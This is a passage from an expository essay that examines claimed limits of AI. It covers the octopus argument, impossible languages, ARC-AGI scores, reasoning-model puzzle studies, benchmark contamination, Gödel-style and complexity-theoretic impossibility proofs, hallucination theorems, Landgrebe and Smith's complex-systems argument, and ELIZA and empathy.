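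Bender and Koller also gave GPT-2 the bear prompt. One continuation included advice to take a stick, punch the bear and run to the store. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and can explain how to build a small catapult. These answers are less decisive counterexamples than GPT-3's sums, because developers also train current chatbots on pictures, people's ratings of answers, and programs whose results a computer can check. Bender and Koller had said that a learner might acquire some meaning from such additions. Their thesis therefore does not cover these chatbots, and it does not prove that ChatGPT understands nothing, though some people cite it as proof.

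Bender still defends the thesis. In a 2023 essay, *Thought experiment in the National Library of Thailand*, she asks readers who know no Thai to imagine being locked in that library with every picture book and bilingual dictionary removed. She argues that they would not learn what the words mean, however long they studied the patterns in the text. Others reject her definition of meaning. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which a model could learn from text. People understand words such as "justice" or "electron" without having seen either.

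The disagreement over definitions is hard to settle, and it makes the thesis difficult to test. Bender and Koller discuss programs that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without translated examples. They write that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, that would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might only show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Someone who reasons this way can keep the thesis whatever a machine does.

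Their argument about the reader is stronger. A accepts the octopus's reply about the catapult because A reads meaning into it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this tendency "linguistic pareidolia", after the habit of seeing faces in clouds. They recommend separating what a system observably does from claims about the capacities behind it. That is good advice for judging small talk, but it matters less when the output has to work in practice, because a badly designed catapult will fail however generously the reader interprets the design.

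### Chomsky's impossible languages

In March 2023, Noam Chomsky, one of the most influential linguists of the last century, and two co-authors made a different objection in *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023). They wrote that people are born with a "universal grammar" that limits which languages they can learn. Programs like ChatGPT have no such limit, they said, and learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". They concluded that machine learning of this kind has "ineradicable defects".

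An impossible language breaks the principles that linguists think all human languages share. Human grammars depend on how words group into phrases. No known language places "not" according to whether a sentence has an odd or even number of words, because such a rule ignores phrases completely. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) describes an early experiment from the 1990s, in which researchers taught an invented language called Epun to Christopher, a man with an exceptional gift for languages. Neither he nor the comparison groups could learn the Epun rules that ignored sentence structure.

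Chomsky and his co-authors also wrote that a program like ChatGPT may well take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John refuses to talk to people, when it means that nobody can reason with him. Today's chatbots interpret the sentence correctly. The article reprints a long conversation with ChatGPT about the ethics of making Mars habitable, so its authors had access to the program, but they do not report asking it about this sentence.

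Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim about impossible languages in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They altered a collection of English texts to create several impossible languages, then trained small versions of GPT-2 on each language and on real English. The models trained on real English reached lower perplexity, meaning they predicted the next piece of text better, in fewer training steps. This contradicts the claim that language models learn possible and impossible languages with "equal facility".

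In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) defend Chomsky's broader point. The op-ed had relied on their 2020 experiments with an older type of network. They point out that the hardest language in the newer study consisted of randomly shuffled words, so it had no structure to learn. The next hardest language used a different fixed shuffle for each sentence length, so learning it amounts to learning many scrambled languages at once. Several others were almost as easy as English. Bowers and Mitchell found the same pattern in later studies, including some in which models readily learned text that ran partly or wholly backwards.

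Another reply, *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones* (2024), states a further objection in its title. Constituents are groups of words that form phrases. To find out whether a model shares the human preference for rules about phrases, researchers need to compare such a rule with an equally complicated one based on counting words, because any learner might find a more complicated rule harder.

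Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, tested models on whole sentences in reverse and on the odd-or-even rule for negation. GPT-2's prediction error on reversed text was up to 2.25 times its error on normal English. The negation rule was clearly harder in a small set of simple sentences but made almost no difference in a larger, more natural collection. An older kind of network performed about the same on all the languages. Wang and Ma trained each model only once per language, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

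"Equal facility" is therefore not true of every impossible language. Bowers and Mitchell argue that the failures are unsurprising, since "no free lunch" theorems imply that any learner that does well on some kinds of data must do badly on others. But if so, the op-ed was wrong to call ChatGPT "unlimited" in what it can learn. Bowers and Mitchell's narrower point, that language models are doubtful models of how children learn, holds up better, because they learn some languages that people apparently cannot and need vastly more text than a child hears.

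None of this shows that a language model must be bad at English. A learner that could also master Epun would be less like a person, but it could still be good at English. Chomsky and his co-authors moved from a claim about how machines learn to one about what they can do, and the second has proved much less accurate.

### ARC-AGI, from coloured grids to games

Even after language models succeeded with language, skeptics could still object that they might fail on really new problems, because a system trained on most of the internet has seen something similar to nearly every question people ask. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, built a test for this in 2019. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argued that skill at a task says little about intelligence if developers can produce that skill through unlimited practice. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires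 new skills.

His test, now called ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle has its own hidden rule and shows a few examples of an input grid and the output that the rule produces from it. The solver has to work out the rule, which might be to fill every enclosed area with yellow, and apply it to a new grid. This takes only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

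| Version | Task | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, 2019 | Find the rule behind a few pairs of grids | About 20% in a 2020 contest | 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2, 2025 | The same, with rules that interact or depend on context | Low single digits at launch | Over 50% for GPT-5.2 in late 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | Work out the rules and goal of a game by playing it | 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.7% or 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, depending on the harness |

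For about five years ARC-AGI-1 was good evidence for the objection, because ordinary language models did badly on it even as they improved at almost everything else. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with far more computing power. Chollet called this a real advance in adapting to new tasks. He also said that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles and so was not artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most mental tasks.

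The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions. The player must find out by experimenting what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people, so it is not just the share of games won. People can solve all the games. In July, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a score of 30.16 percent for Claude Opus 5, up from half a percent for the best model that spring.

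On 3 September 2026 the foundation published two results for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software around a model in a test, including its tools and memory. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, while the Provider Adapter harness used features OpenAI had designed to manage context. In a long game, the record of past moves can grow beyond what a model can use well, so software has to decide what to keep, shorten or drop.

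OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation treats 62.7 percent as the figure to use when comparing models, and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. The two numbers come from the same model on the same day, so they don't show progress from one to the other.

The 99.9 percent result refutes the claim that no AI system can learn these games about as efficiently as people do, because a model together with its memory software is an AI system. With a plain harness, the model still fell well short of that efficiency. Neither result shows how Astra would cope with a new job or a broken machine, where nobody has guaranteed that the problem is small, fair and solvable. Still, the gap that ARC-AGI-3 was built to expose had mostly closed within six months.

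### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a well-known critique of models that write out a chain of thought, often called reasoning models. They tested several of these models on four puzzles that they could make longer step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

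Ordinary language models did as well as the reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, but the reasoning models had a clear advantage on harder ones. Once the puzzles passed a certain size, both kinds of model solved almost none of them. The reasoning models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size, even though they had room for more. Giving them the method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt hardly helped. News reports presented the study as proof that these models do not really reason.

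The best-known reply appeared within days. Alex Lawsen wrote *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* with help from the language model Claude, which he listed as a co-author. Although Lawsen later said that he had started the piece as a joke and that it contained mistakes, two of its objections were serious.

One was about the length of the answers, because the models had to write out every move and could produce at most about 64,000 tokens, the pieces of words in which language models read and write. If a move takes around ten tokens, the solution for fifteen disks takes about 328,000, so no model could have written it in full. Lawsen reported that models did well with fifteen disks when he asked for a short program that prints the moves.

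The other, more serious objection was that the study included puzzles with no solution. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the Apple researchers counted every answer to these cases as a failure.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated both experiments in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When they used only solvable versions of River Crossing, models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. But models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when the researchers let them work in stages. Eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens at the same rate, which is well within the limit.

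So the output limit explains the failures on the largest towers but not the first failures. Ordinary slips may explain some of the others, because they add up over many moves. A system that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time completes 255 moves correctly about 77 percent of the time, but 1,023 moves only about 36 percent. This drop in reliability is one reason researchers now measure how long a task a system can complete. Slips do not explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder, a finding that survived the criticism.

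The Apple study therefore did find a weakness in the models of early 2025, which could not reliably carry out a long, simple procedure by writing down each step. This was an experimental result about particular models, not a mathematical proof of the kind some researchers have offered for limits on the underlying networks. By November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues had a system that solved the tower with twenty disks, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes how separate calls to a language model voted on each move. The researchers supplied the strategy, so this doesn't show that a model can plan such a task alone, but it does show that the collapse was not a limit on systems built from language models.

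### One failed prompt

Many claims about what AI cannot do rest on far less evidence than the Apple study, often on a single conversation. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, a single try will fail 90 percent of the time, and twenty tries in a row will all fail about 12 percent of the time. A screenshot of a silly answer therefore cannot show whether the model never succeeds or sometimes does.

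Repeating a failed prompt is not enough to show that a model cannot do a task, because the wording can be the cause of the failure. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues reported that adding "Let's think step by step" raised one model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7 to 78.7 percent. Without the extra sentence, a tester would have concluded that the model could not do most of these problems.

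Bender and Koller noticed this too. GPT-2's advice about the bear depended on which characters appeared in the prompt. A prompt with an unnamed survivalist produced some of the best answers they found, while one with Crocodile Dundee, the hero of a film comedy, produced advice to hug the bear and die. None of the advice was useful, so their conclusion about GPT-2 was fair, but a few prompts to one model were not enough evidence for a judgement about all pure language models.

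A tester should also give the model the tools and space that a person would have, and check whether newer models fail less often. Scores that stay flat across several generations are much better evidence of a limit than any number of odd answers from one model.

### High scores that mislead

A high score needs just as much checking, because language models learn from web text that includes benchmark questions, often with answers. Researchers call this contamination. A model that has seen the answers may look capable when it has only remembered them.

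Searching the training text for exact copies of the questions does not solve this, because a question can appear in different words. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) concludes that a model trained on reworded questions may do well on a benchmark without being able to handle anything very different. Chollet's private puzzles and the unreleased Winograd schemas were attempts to avoid the problem. Even then, developers can train a model on thousands of similar puzzles, as several did with Winograd sentences.

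Tests can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems from public projects. A model has to fix each problem by changing the code, and automatic tests check whether it succeeded. For about a year and a half, AI companies quoted their scores on the benchmark as evidence of programming ability.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said that it no longer measured coding ability well. OpenAI staff had examined 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of these (59.4 percent) had tests that rejected correct solutions, for example by requiring something the problem description never mentioned. The staff also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September.

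Contamination raises models' scores and bad tests lower them. The two faults can also combine, because a model that has memorized the original programmers' fix may pass a test that a correct but different solution would fail. The 82 faulty problems make up about 16 percent of the benchmark, so a score much above 84 percent is reason to suspect that a model was lucky or had seen the answers. Anyone who cited the 138 stubborn problems as proof of what AI programmers cannot do would have been relying, in more than half the cases, on tests that could reject a correct answer.

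## Mathematical arguments for permanent limits

A proof that AI cannot do something would be better evidence than any number of failed prompts or low benchmark scores, because no new model could overturn it. But a theorem applies only to machines that meet its assumptions, so anyone who uses one to argue for a limit on AI has to check that real systems meet those assumptions and that people don't.

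### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a limit on formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. For any system S that can express basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list, he showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "S does not prove G". If S is consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its negation, then S cannot prove G. This is what G states, so G is true.

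Turing discussed a similar result of his own in 1950. For any machine that answers yes-or-no questions, there are some questions about machines that it will answer wrongly or never answer. One is whether a certain other machine will ever answer "Yes" to anything. Some people took this as proof that the human intellect is superior. Turing replied that nobody had shown that the human intellect has no such limits. He accepted that people feel a genuine superiority when a machine answers wrongly, but pointed out that they often give wrong answers themselves. He added that each such victory is over only one machine, and another machine might answer the question correctly.

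The Oxford philosopher John Lucas revived the argument in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961). He reasoned that if a person's mind were a machine, some formal system S would describe it. But the person can see that the Gödel sentence of S is true, and S cannot prove it, so S does not describe the person's mind. The same holds for any other formal system, so the mind is not a machine. The physicist Roger Penrose extended this argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and suggested that the brain relies on physical processes that no computer can calculate. Guerzhoy (2026) notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that Penrose allows that thinking may be some kind of computation, though not the kind ordinary computers do.

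The weak step is that the person "can see" that G is true. Anyone can prove that *if* S is consistent, then G is true, but S can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the person must also know that S is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, S cannot prove this if it is consistent. Lucas's argument therefore requires people to know that the system describing their own mind is consistent, even though nobody has ever seen this system and most people hold some contradictory beliefs. Even experts cannot always tell whether a short list of axioms is consistent. Gottlob Frege believed that his axioms for arithmetic were consistent until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 with a contradiction.

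The philosopher Hilary Putnam published this objection in 1960, and later versions of the argument have not overcome it. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) says that no earlier theorem avoided assuming that people are infallible, and offers a new one meant to do so.

Gödel's theorem also applies poorly to language models. It restricts what a consistent system can prove from fixed axioms, but a chatbot can print any sentence, including G, and often contradicts itself. Turing noted in 1947 that theorems of this kind restrict only machines that never make mistakes.

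The argument still appears in new forms. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) treats a language model as a formal system and argues that training can never remove all its limits, because each round produces a new system with its own undecidable statement. This may be so, but the same is true of a mathematician who adopts a new axiom. It also doesn't follow that any of these statements is part of a task someone wants done.

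### Perceptrons and exclusive-or

The best-known theorem about neural networks concerns the perceptron, a simple learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. This form cannot compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

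Suppose that weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold t did the job. Then:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ t.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > t.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > t.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Adding the second and third lines gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t. This contradicts the last line, so no weights work, however long the training lasts.

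Adding a hidden layer, which is a layer of units between the inputs and the output, solves the problem. One hidden unit can output 1 when the inputs add up to more than 0.5, and another can output 1 when they add up to more than 1.5. The output unit subtracts the second unit's output from the first's and outputs 1 if the result is more than 0.5.

| Inputs | First hidden unit (at least one) | Second hidden unit (both) | Output |
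|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied a more powerful version, in which many detectors each examine part of an image and a single weighted sum combines their outputs. They proved that a perceptron can compute parity, which is whether the number of black points is odd, only if at least one detector examines the whole image. Parity extends exclusive-or to many inputs. They also proved that if each detector examines only a limited number of points, the machine cannot determine whether a figure in a large image is all in one piece.

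Those theorems still hold, but they do not cover networks with trained hidden layers. Minsky and Papert knew that networks with hidden layers could compute more, but nobody had a good way to train them. They offered only an "intuitive judgment" that adding layers would be "sterile", and called for research to confirm or reject it. Many readers nevertheless took the book as a verdict on all neural networks. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a method of training hidden layers, and their examples included exclusive-or and parity.

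Guerzhoy distinguishes the proved claim, that one kind of network cannot represent certain functions at all, from the broader reading, that networks with several layers could not handle complicated functions at any practical size. The broader reading is a claim about the resources needed. Papert had faulted Dreyfus for not asking what much larger machines could do, and it was also worth asking what extra layers could do.

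### Transformers and chain of thought

Parity came up again in research on transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer processes text through a fixed number of layers, no matter how long the text is. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position in the text take in information from other positions, and a small network then processes the result.

In 2020 Michael Hahn proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot compute parity (whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd or even number of 1s) for inputs of every length if each attention unit looks only at the position it scores highest. Real transformers take a weighted average over many positions. Hahn showed that in these, if the network's calculations are smooth enough, changing one input symbol affects the output less as the input gets longer. But changing a single 0 to 1 always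 reverses the parity, so the network's confidence in the right answer must fall towards chance. Two years later, David Chiang and Peter Cholak built a transformer with averaging attention that gets parity right at every length. Its confidence also shrinks, but they showed that this can be prevented by a normalisation step that real transformers have and Hahn's proof did not cover.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2023) proved a broader result about transformers whose internal numbers have limited precision, with a number of digits that grows only as the logarithm of the text's length. In a single pass, such a transformer can do no more than a fixed-depth circuit of threshold gates, which work much like perceptrons. These circuits can compute parity, but they probably cannot track five cups through an arbitrarily long list of rearrangements. Most theorists believe this problem is too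 hard for such circuits, but nobody has proved it.

These limits apply to a model that has to answer immediately. A model that writes a chain of thought passes its own intermediate text back through all its layers. To find the parity of 1, 0, 1, 1, it can write the parity so far after each digit, giving 1, 1, 0, 1. Each step only has to combine the last result with the next digit. In a 2024 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much such steps add to what a model can compute, under some assumptions about the network's design.

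| Intermediate steps for an input of length n | Yes-or-no problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most those that fixed-depth threshold circuits can solve |
| About log n | Only slightly more |
| About n | Every problem solvable in one reading with a fixed amount of memory, including parity and the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² | Exactly those an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a power of n |

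People also need intermediate steps for some tasks, such as checking whether a page contains an odd number of ones. The results explain why a model may fail when it answers immediately and succeed when it writes out its work. The positive results concern whether suitable weights exist, so they don't guarantee that training will find them or that the model will avoid mistakes over thousands of steps. The negative results are also limited as a guide to practice, because they concern inputs of unlimited length, and a large enough transformer can handle any particular length.

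### Is hallucination inevitable?

Some recent papers claim that no improvement can stop language models from hallucinating, which usually means stating falsehoods with confidence. One of the most ambitious, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025), claims that "hallucination-free LLMs are mathematically impossible". It counts any answer that differs from the correct one as a hallucination.

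The first proof lists all possible models and all possible questions. It then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's output, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's output, and so on, so every model is wrong on at least one question.

The proof constructs the truth from the models' answers, but real facts, such as the capital of France, don't depend on any model's answer. The proof shows that no model would be right under every conceivable set of facts, which is much weaker than showing that every model must be wrong about the actual facts. It would also apply to a list of people if a computer could carry out the procedure that their answers follow.

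Mohsin and colleagues also claim that each model must be wrong infinitely often. The proof as printed assigns question k to the model whose number is the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the proof still guarantees only one error per model. Assigning the questions to model 0, then models 0 and 1, then models 0, 1 and 2, and so on would repair the proof, but the correct answers would still be made up for the proof.

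Another of their proofs uses the halting problem and does concern real facts. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. A model that answers yes or no every time must therefore make infinitely many mistakes. If it made only a finite number, someone could add a table of corrections and solve the halting problem. But people have no general method either, and the proof does not cover models that can answer "I don't know". In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, described a trivial system that would never hallucinate, though it would not be very useful. It answers questions from a fixed database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise says it doesn't know.

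The most practical of these results concerns arbitrary facts. If each of a million facts is as unpredictable as a coin toss, a model cannot infer one from the others and has to encounter each of them. For example, a model that guesses an obscure person's birthday will usually be wrong, and so will a person, but both can look the date up or admit that they don't know it.

Mohsin and colleagues also call several other faults intrinsic, such as poor use of long documents and unreliable reasoning. They trace the first partly to a lack of training on distant positions in a text, and the second to training that rewards predicting text instead of reasoning correctly. The paper proposes remedies, and developers can change both kinds of training. They have already trained models on problems whose answers a computer can check.

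### Is human-like AI too hard to learn?

Some problems can be solved in principle but would take longer than the age of the universe. Computer scientists call a problem intractable if every method of solving it takes time that grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. In their much-discussed article *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that creating human-like AI by learning from data is intractable.

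The argument concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. She has to find a program, no larger than a given size, that picks behaviour a human might show. The program only has to do noticeably better than chance, and her method only has to find one some of the time.

The proof compares her task with a problem already known to be hard. In that problem, someone provides a stream of examples, each a string of digits labeled 0 or 1. They promise that either a small program predicts every label correctly, or no small program does meaningfully better than guessing. The problem is to determine which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, given standard assumptions.

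Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method for her task. She could feed it the labelled strings as if they were situations and behaviours, then test the resulting program on fresh examples. If the program did noticeably better than chance, a perfect program would have to exist, and if it kept failing, there would probably be none. She would have solved the hard problem quickly, which is supposed to be impossible, so she cannot have a fast method.

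Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They call existing systems "decoys" that seem human-like only because people have not tested them rigorously enough.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies the flaw in the proof. The proof requires Dr Ingenia's method to work on any data that a computer could generate efficiently, including the labelled strings from the hard problem. But her task was to learn human behaviour, which has a lot of structure. Human chess moves, for instance, nearly always obey the rules of chess. A method could therefore work well on human behaviour and fail completely on the labelled strings.

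If the proof were sound, it would still hold with "human behaviour" replaced by "image recognition" throughout. It would then show that a computer cannot feasibly learn to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, but neural networks learned to do this in 2012. The proof would even show that a computer cannot learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues proved that no fast method can learn everything learnable, which theorists already knew. No person can learn everything learnable either, but children learn to behave like people from limited experience, presumably because they start with helpful biases. Guerzhoy argues that a repaired proof would have to define human-like behaviour precisely and rule out every such bias. He doesn't claim that such a proof is impossible, or that anyone has proved human-like AI feasible.

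Mathematics has the same gap between the hardest cases and the ones people care about. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) accepts that finding proofs is hard in general, but points out that this result covers infinitely many statements and doesn't show how hard the next interesting theorem will be. Automated provers have already settled some open questions. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, similarly observes that AI and better computing now deliver most of the practical benefits of a fast method for solving a huge class of hard problems, even though nobody has found such a method and encryption remains unbroken.

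*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) shows how severe worst-case standards can be. If an agent is tested on every possible mixture of a fixed set of tasks, its lowest average score equals its score on its worst task, because one of the mixtures contains only that task. By that standard, a brilliant surgeon who cannot read Thai scores zero if the set includes reading Thai. The paper sensibly concludes that anyone who claims general ability has to state which tasks the claim covers.

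Guerzhoy also argues from evolution. If no physical process could feasibly produce beings with human-level language, our own existence would be an almost incredible accident. A defender of the proof could answer that evolution solved a different problem, since it did not learn from records of human behaviour. But Dr Ingenia may use any method, so she could try simulating evolution. The simulation might take her far too long, but that would have to be proved separately.

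### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

In a 2022 book, the AI researcher Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argued that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They defend this claim in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026), published in October. Theirs is the strongest current argument for impossibility, and it does not depend on worst cases or invented truths.

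Their argument begins with complex systems, which evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings, depend on context and keep changing the range of states they can be in. A human being in a natural and social environment is one such system, and intelligence is a product of the whole system. Computers can only execute algorithms, which implement mathematical models, but mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes. They conclude that no program can reproduce intelligent behaviour, however fast the computer.

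The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin flip multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group grows by 5 percent per round. But a typical player has about as many wins as losses, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 over two rounds, a loss of about 5 percent per round. If every player starts with £100, the average after 100 rounds is about £13,000 because a few players become very rich, while the typical player has 52 pence.

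Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. A low error rate on training examples predicts a low error rate in use only if the training examples and the cases met in use come from the same distribution, roughly the same mix of situations. They argue that human life is non-ergodic and keeps producing situations outside the old mix, so no sample of past behaviour is adequate. They define intelligence as the ability to respond suitably to such situations without preparation, which they say people can do.

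They also answer two theoretical objections. The first is that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. They reply that this doesn't show that training will find the right network, or that intelligence is a fixed function at all. The second is that the brain is a physical system, so a computer could in principle simulate it. As materialists, they accept that the brain is physical, but they argue that a simulation would need the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody could ever measure.

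These replies are good. A perfect copy of a particular brain is probably out of reach, and so is a prediction of everything its owner will do. But even if nobody can model a system exactly, it doesn't follow that no machine can perform as well as that system, so the replies don't show that AI can never match human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith's own gamble is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of algebra describe it completely. They acknowledge that it is much simpler than a real complex system, so the difficulty must come from complexity and not from non-ergodicity alone. The gamble also has a good strategy that requires no predictions. A player who stakes only a quarter of their money each round gains 12.5 percent with a win and loses 10 percent with a loss. A win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.0125, so the typical player slowly gets richer. A program could follow this rule and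 do better than most people who bet everything.

In 1950 Turing answered a similar objection, that a digital computer cannot exactly mimic the nervous system because the nervous system varies continuously. He compared the nervous system to a differential analyser, a calculating machine whose answers vary slightly. A digital computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would give for π, but it could choose at random among values such as 3.13, 3.14 and 3.15 with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would then find it hard to tell the two machines apart.

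A machine can often match human performance without copying the human system, as AlphaGo and driverless taxis showed. Nobody can model city traffic exactly, yet people manage to drive in it. Coping with an open environment therefore does not require an exact model, and Landgrebe and Smith need some other reason why machines could not learn to do it.

Their point about changing situations is a better candidate, and it identifies a real weakness in machine learning. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't make failure certain. Human brains also learned from the past, through evolution and experience, and they have no guarantee about the future either. Guerzhoy observes that whether learning from the past works depends on what our universe is like, so anyone who claims it cannot work needs evidence about the universe. Finding out how well a given system copes with change therefore requires measurement.

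Landgrebe and Smith concede part of this. They cite flaws in SWE-bench Verified and other benchmarks, but accept that bad tests do not prove their thesis. They also write that language models are very effective in software engineering when people carefully review the output. They are less cautious about practical skills that people use without thinking, and say that no relevant training data for these could ever exist. The workers in China who squeeze toothpaste are producing such data, though it may be too little.

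They also predict that tests with constantly renewed material, kept out of training, will show that machines cannot cope with sequences of text absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false, because GPT-3 solved three-digit sums that were mostly new to it. A more impressive example is a 60-year-old problem from the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports that ChatGPT found the main step of the solution for Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, and that leading mathematicians verified it.

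Landgrebe and Smith could reply that such a proof recombines known methods and that their argument concerns situations of a really new kind. That distinction is reasonable, but they would have to say in advance how different a problem must be from the training material before a machine's success counts against it.

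## Empathy: from ELIZA to chatbots rated above doctors, 1966 to 2026

Theorems about computation cannot settle whether AI can empathise, because many people who deny it accept that AI can produce the right words but think empathy requires something more. This dispute goes back to ELIZA, a program that produced its replies using simple rules.

### ELIZA and Weizenbaum

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described the program ELIZA in 1966. Its best-known script imitated a therapist in the style of the psychologist Carl Rogers, who often reflected patients' statements back to them. ELIZA looked for keywords in each typed sentence, split the sentence around the most important one, swapped words such as "my" and "your", and put the pieces into a ready-made reply. If it found no keyword, it typed something like "Please go on." In a conversation Weizenbaum published, a woman types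 that her boyfriend says she is depressed much of the time, and ELIZA answers that it is sorry to hear she is depressed. To produce this reply, ELIZA only had to find one of a few words for feeling bad and copy it.

Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a therapist because therapists can seem ignorant of ordinary things without looking stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says, "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the request has a purpose.

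People's reactions to ELIZA alarmed its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and two colleagues, who had written a similar program, suggested that one computer system could treat several hundred patients an hour.

In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum argued that computers ought not to do certain things, whether or not they can, including any role that calls for respect, understanding and love between people. This is a moral claim rather than a claim about what computers can do, so a chatbot can't refute it by doing the job well. But anyone who accepts it still has to explain what patients lose when a machine treats them, which depends partly on what those patients need from a therapist.

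### Kinds of empathy

*What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) quotes a remark that there may be as many definitions of empathy as there are authors in the field. Three meanings matter most here. *Cognitive empathy* is working out what another person feels and why. *Affective empathy* is feeling something similar in response. *Expressed empathy* consists of words or acts that the recipient or an observer takes as showing understanding and care. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, 2024) adds *motivational empathy*, which is concern for the other person's welfare and a readiness to act on it.

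Suppose a friend has lost her job. You might realise that she is more ashamed than worried, feel a pang yourself, want to help, and say something kind. People can do some of these things without the others. A con artist may understand his victim well and sound warm without caring, while a shy person may care deeply and say nothing useful.

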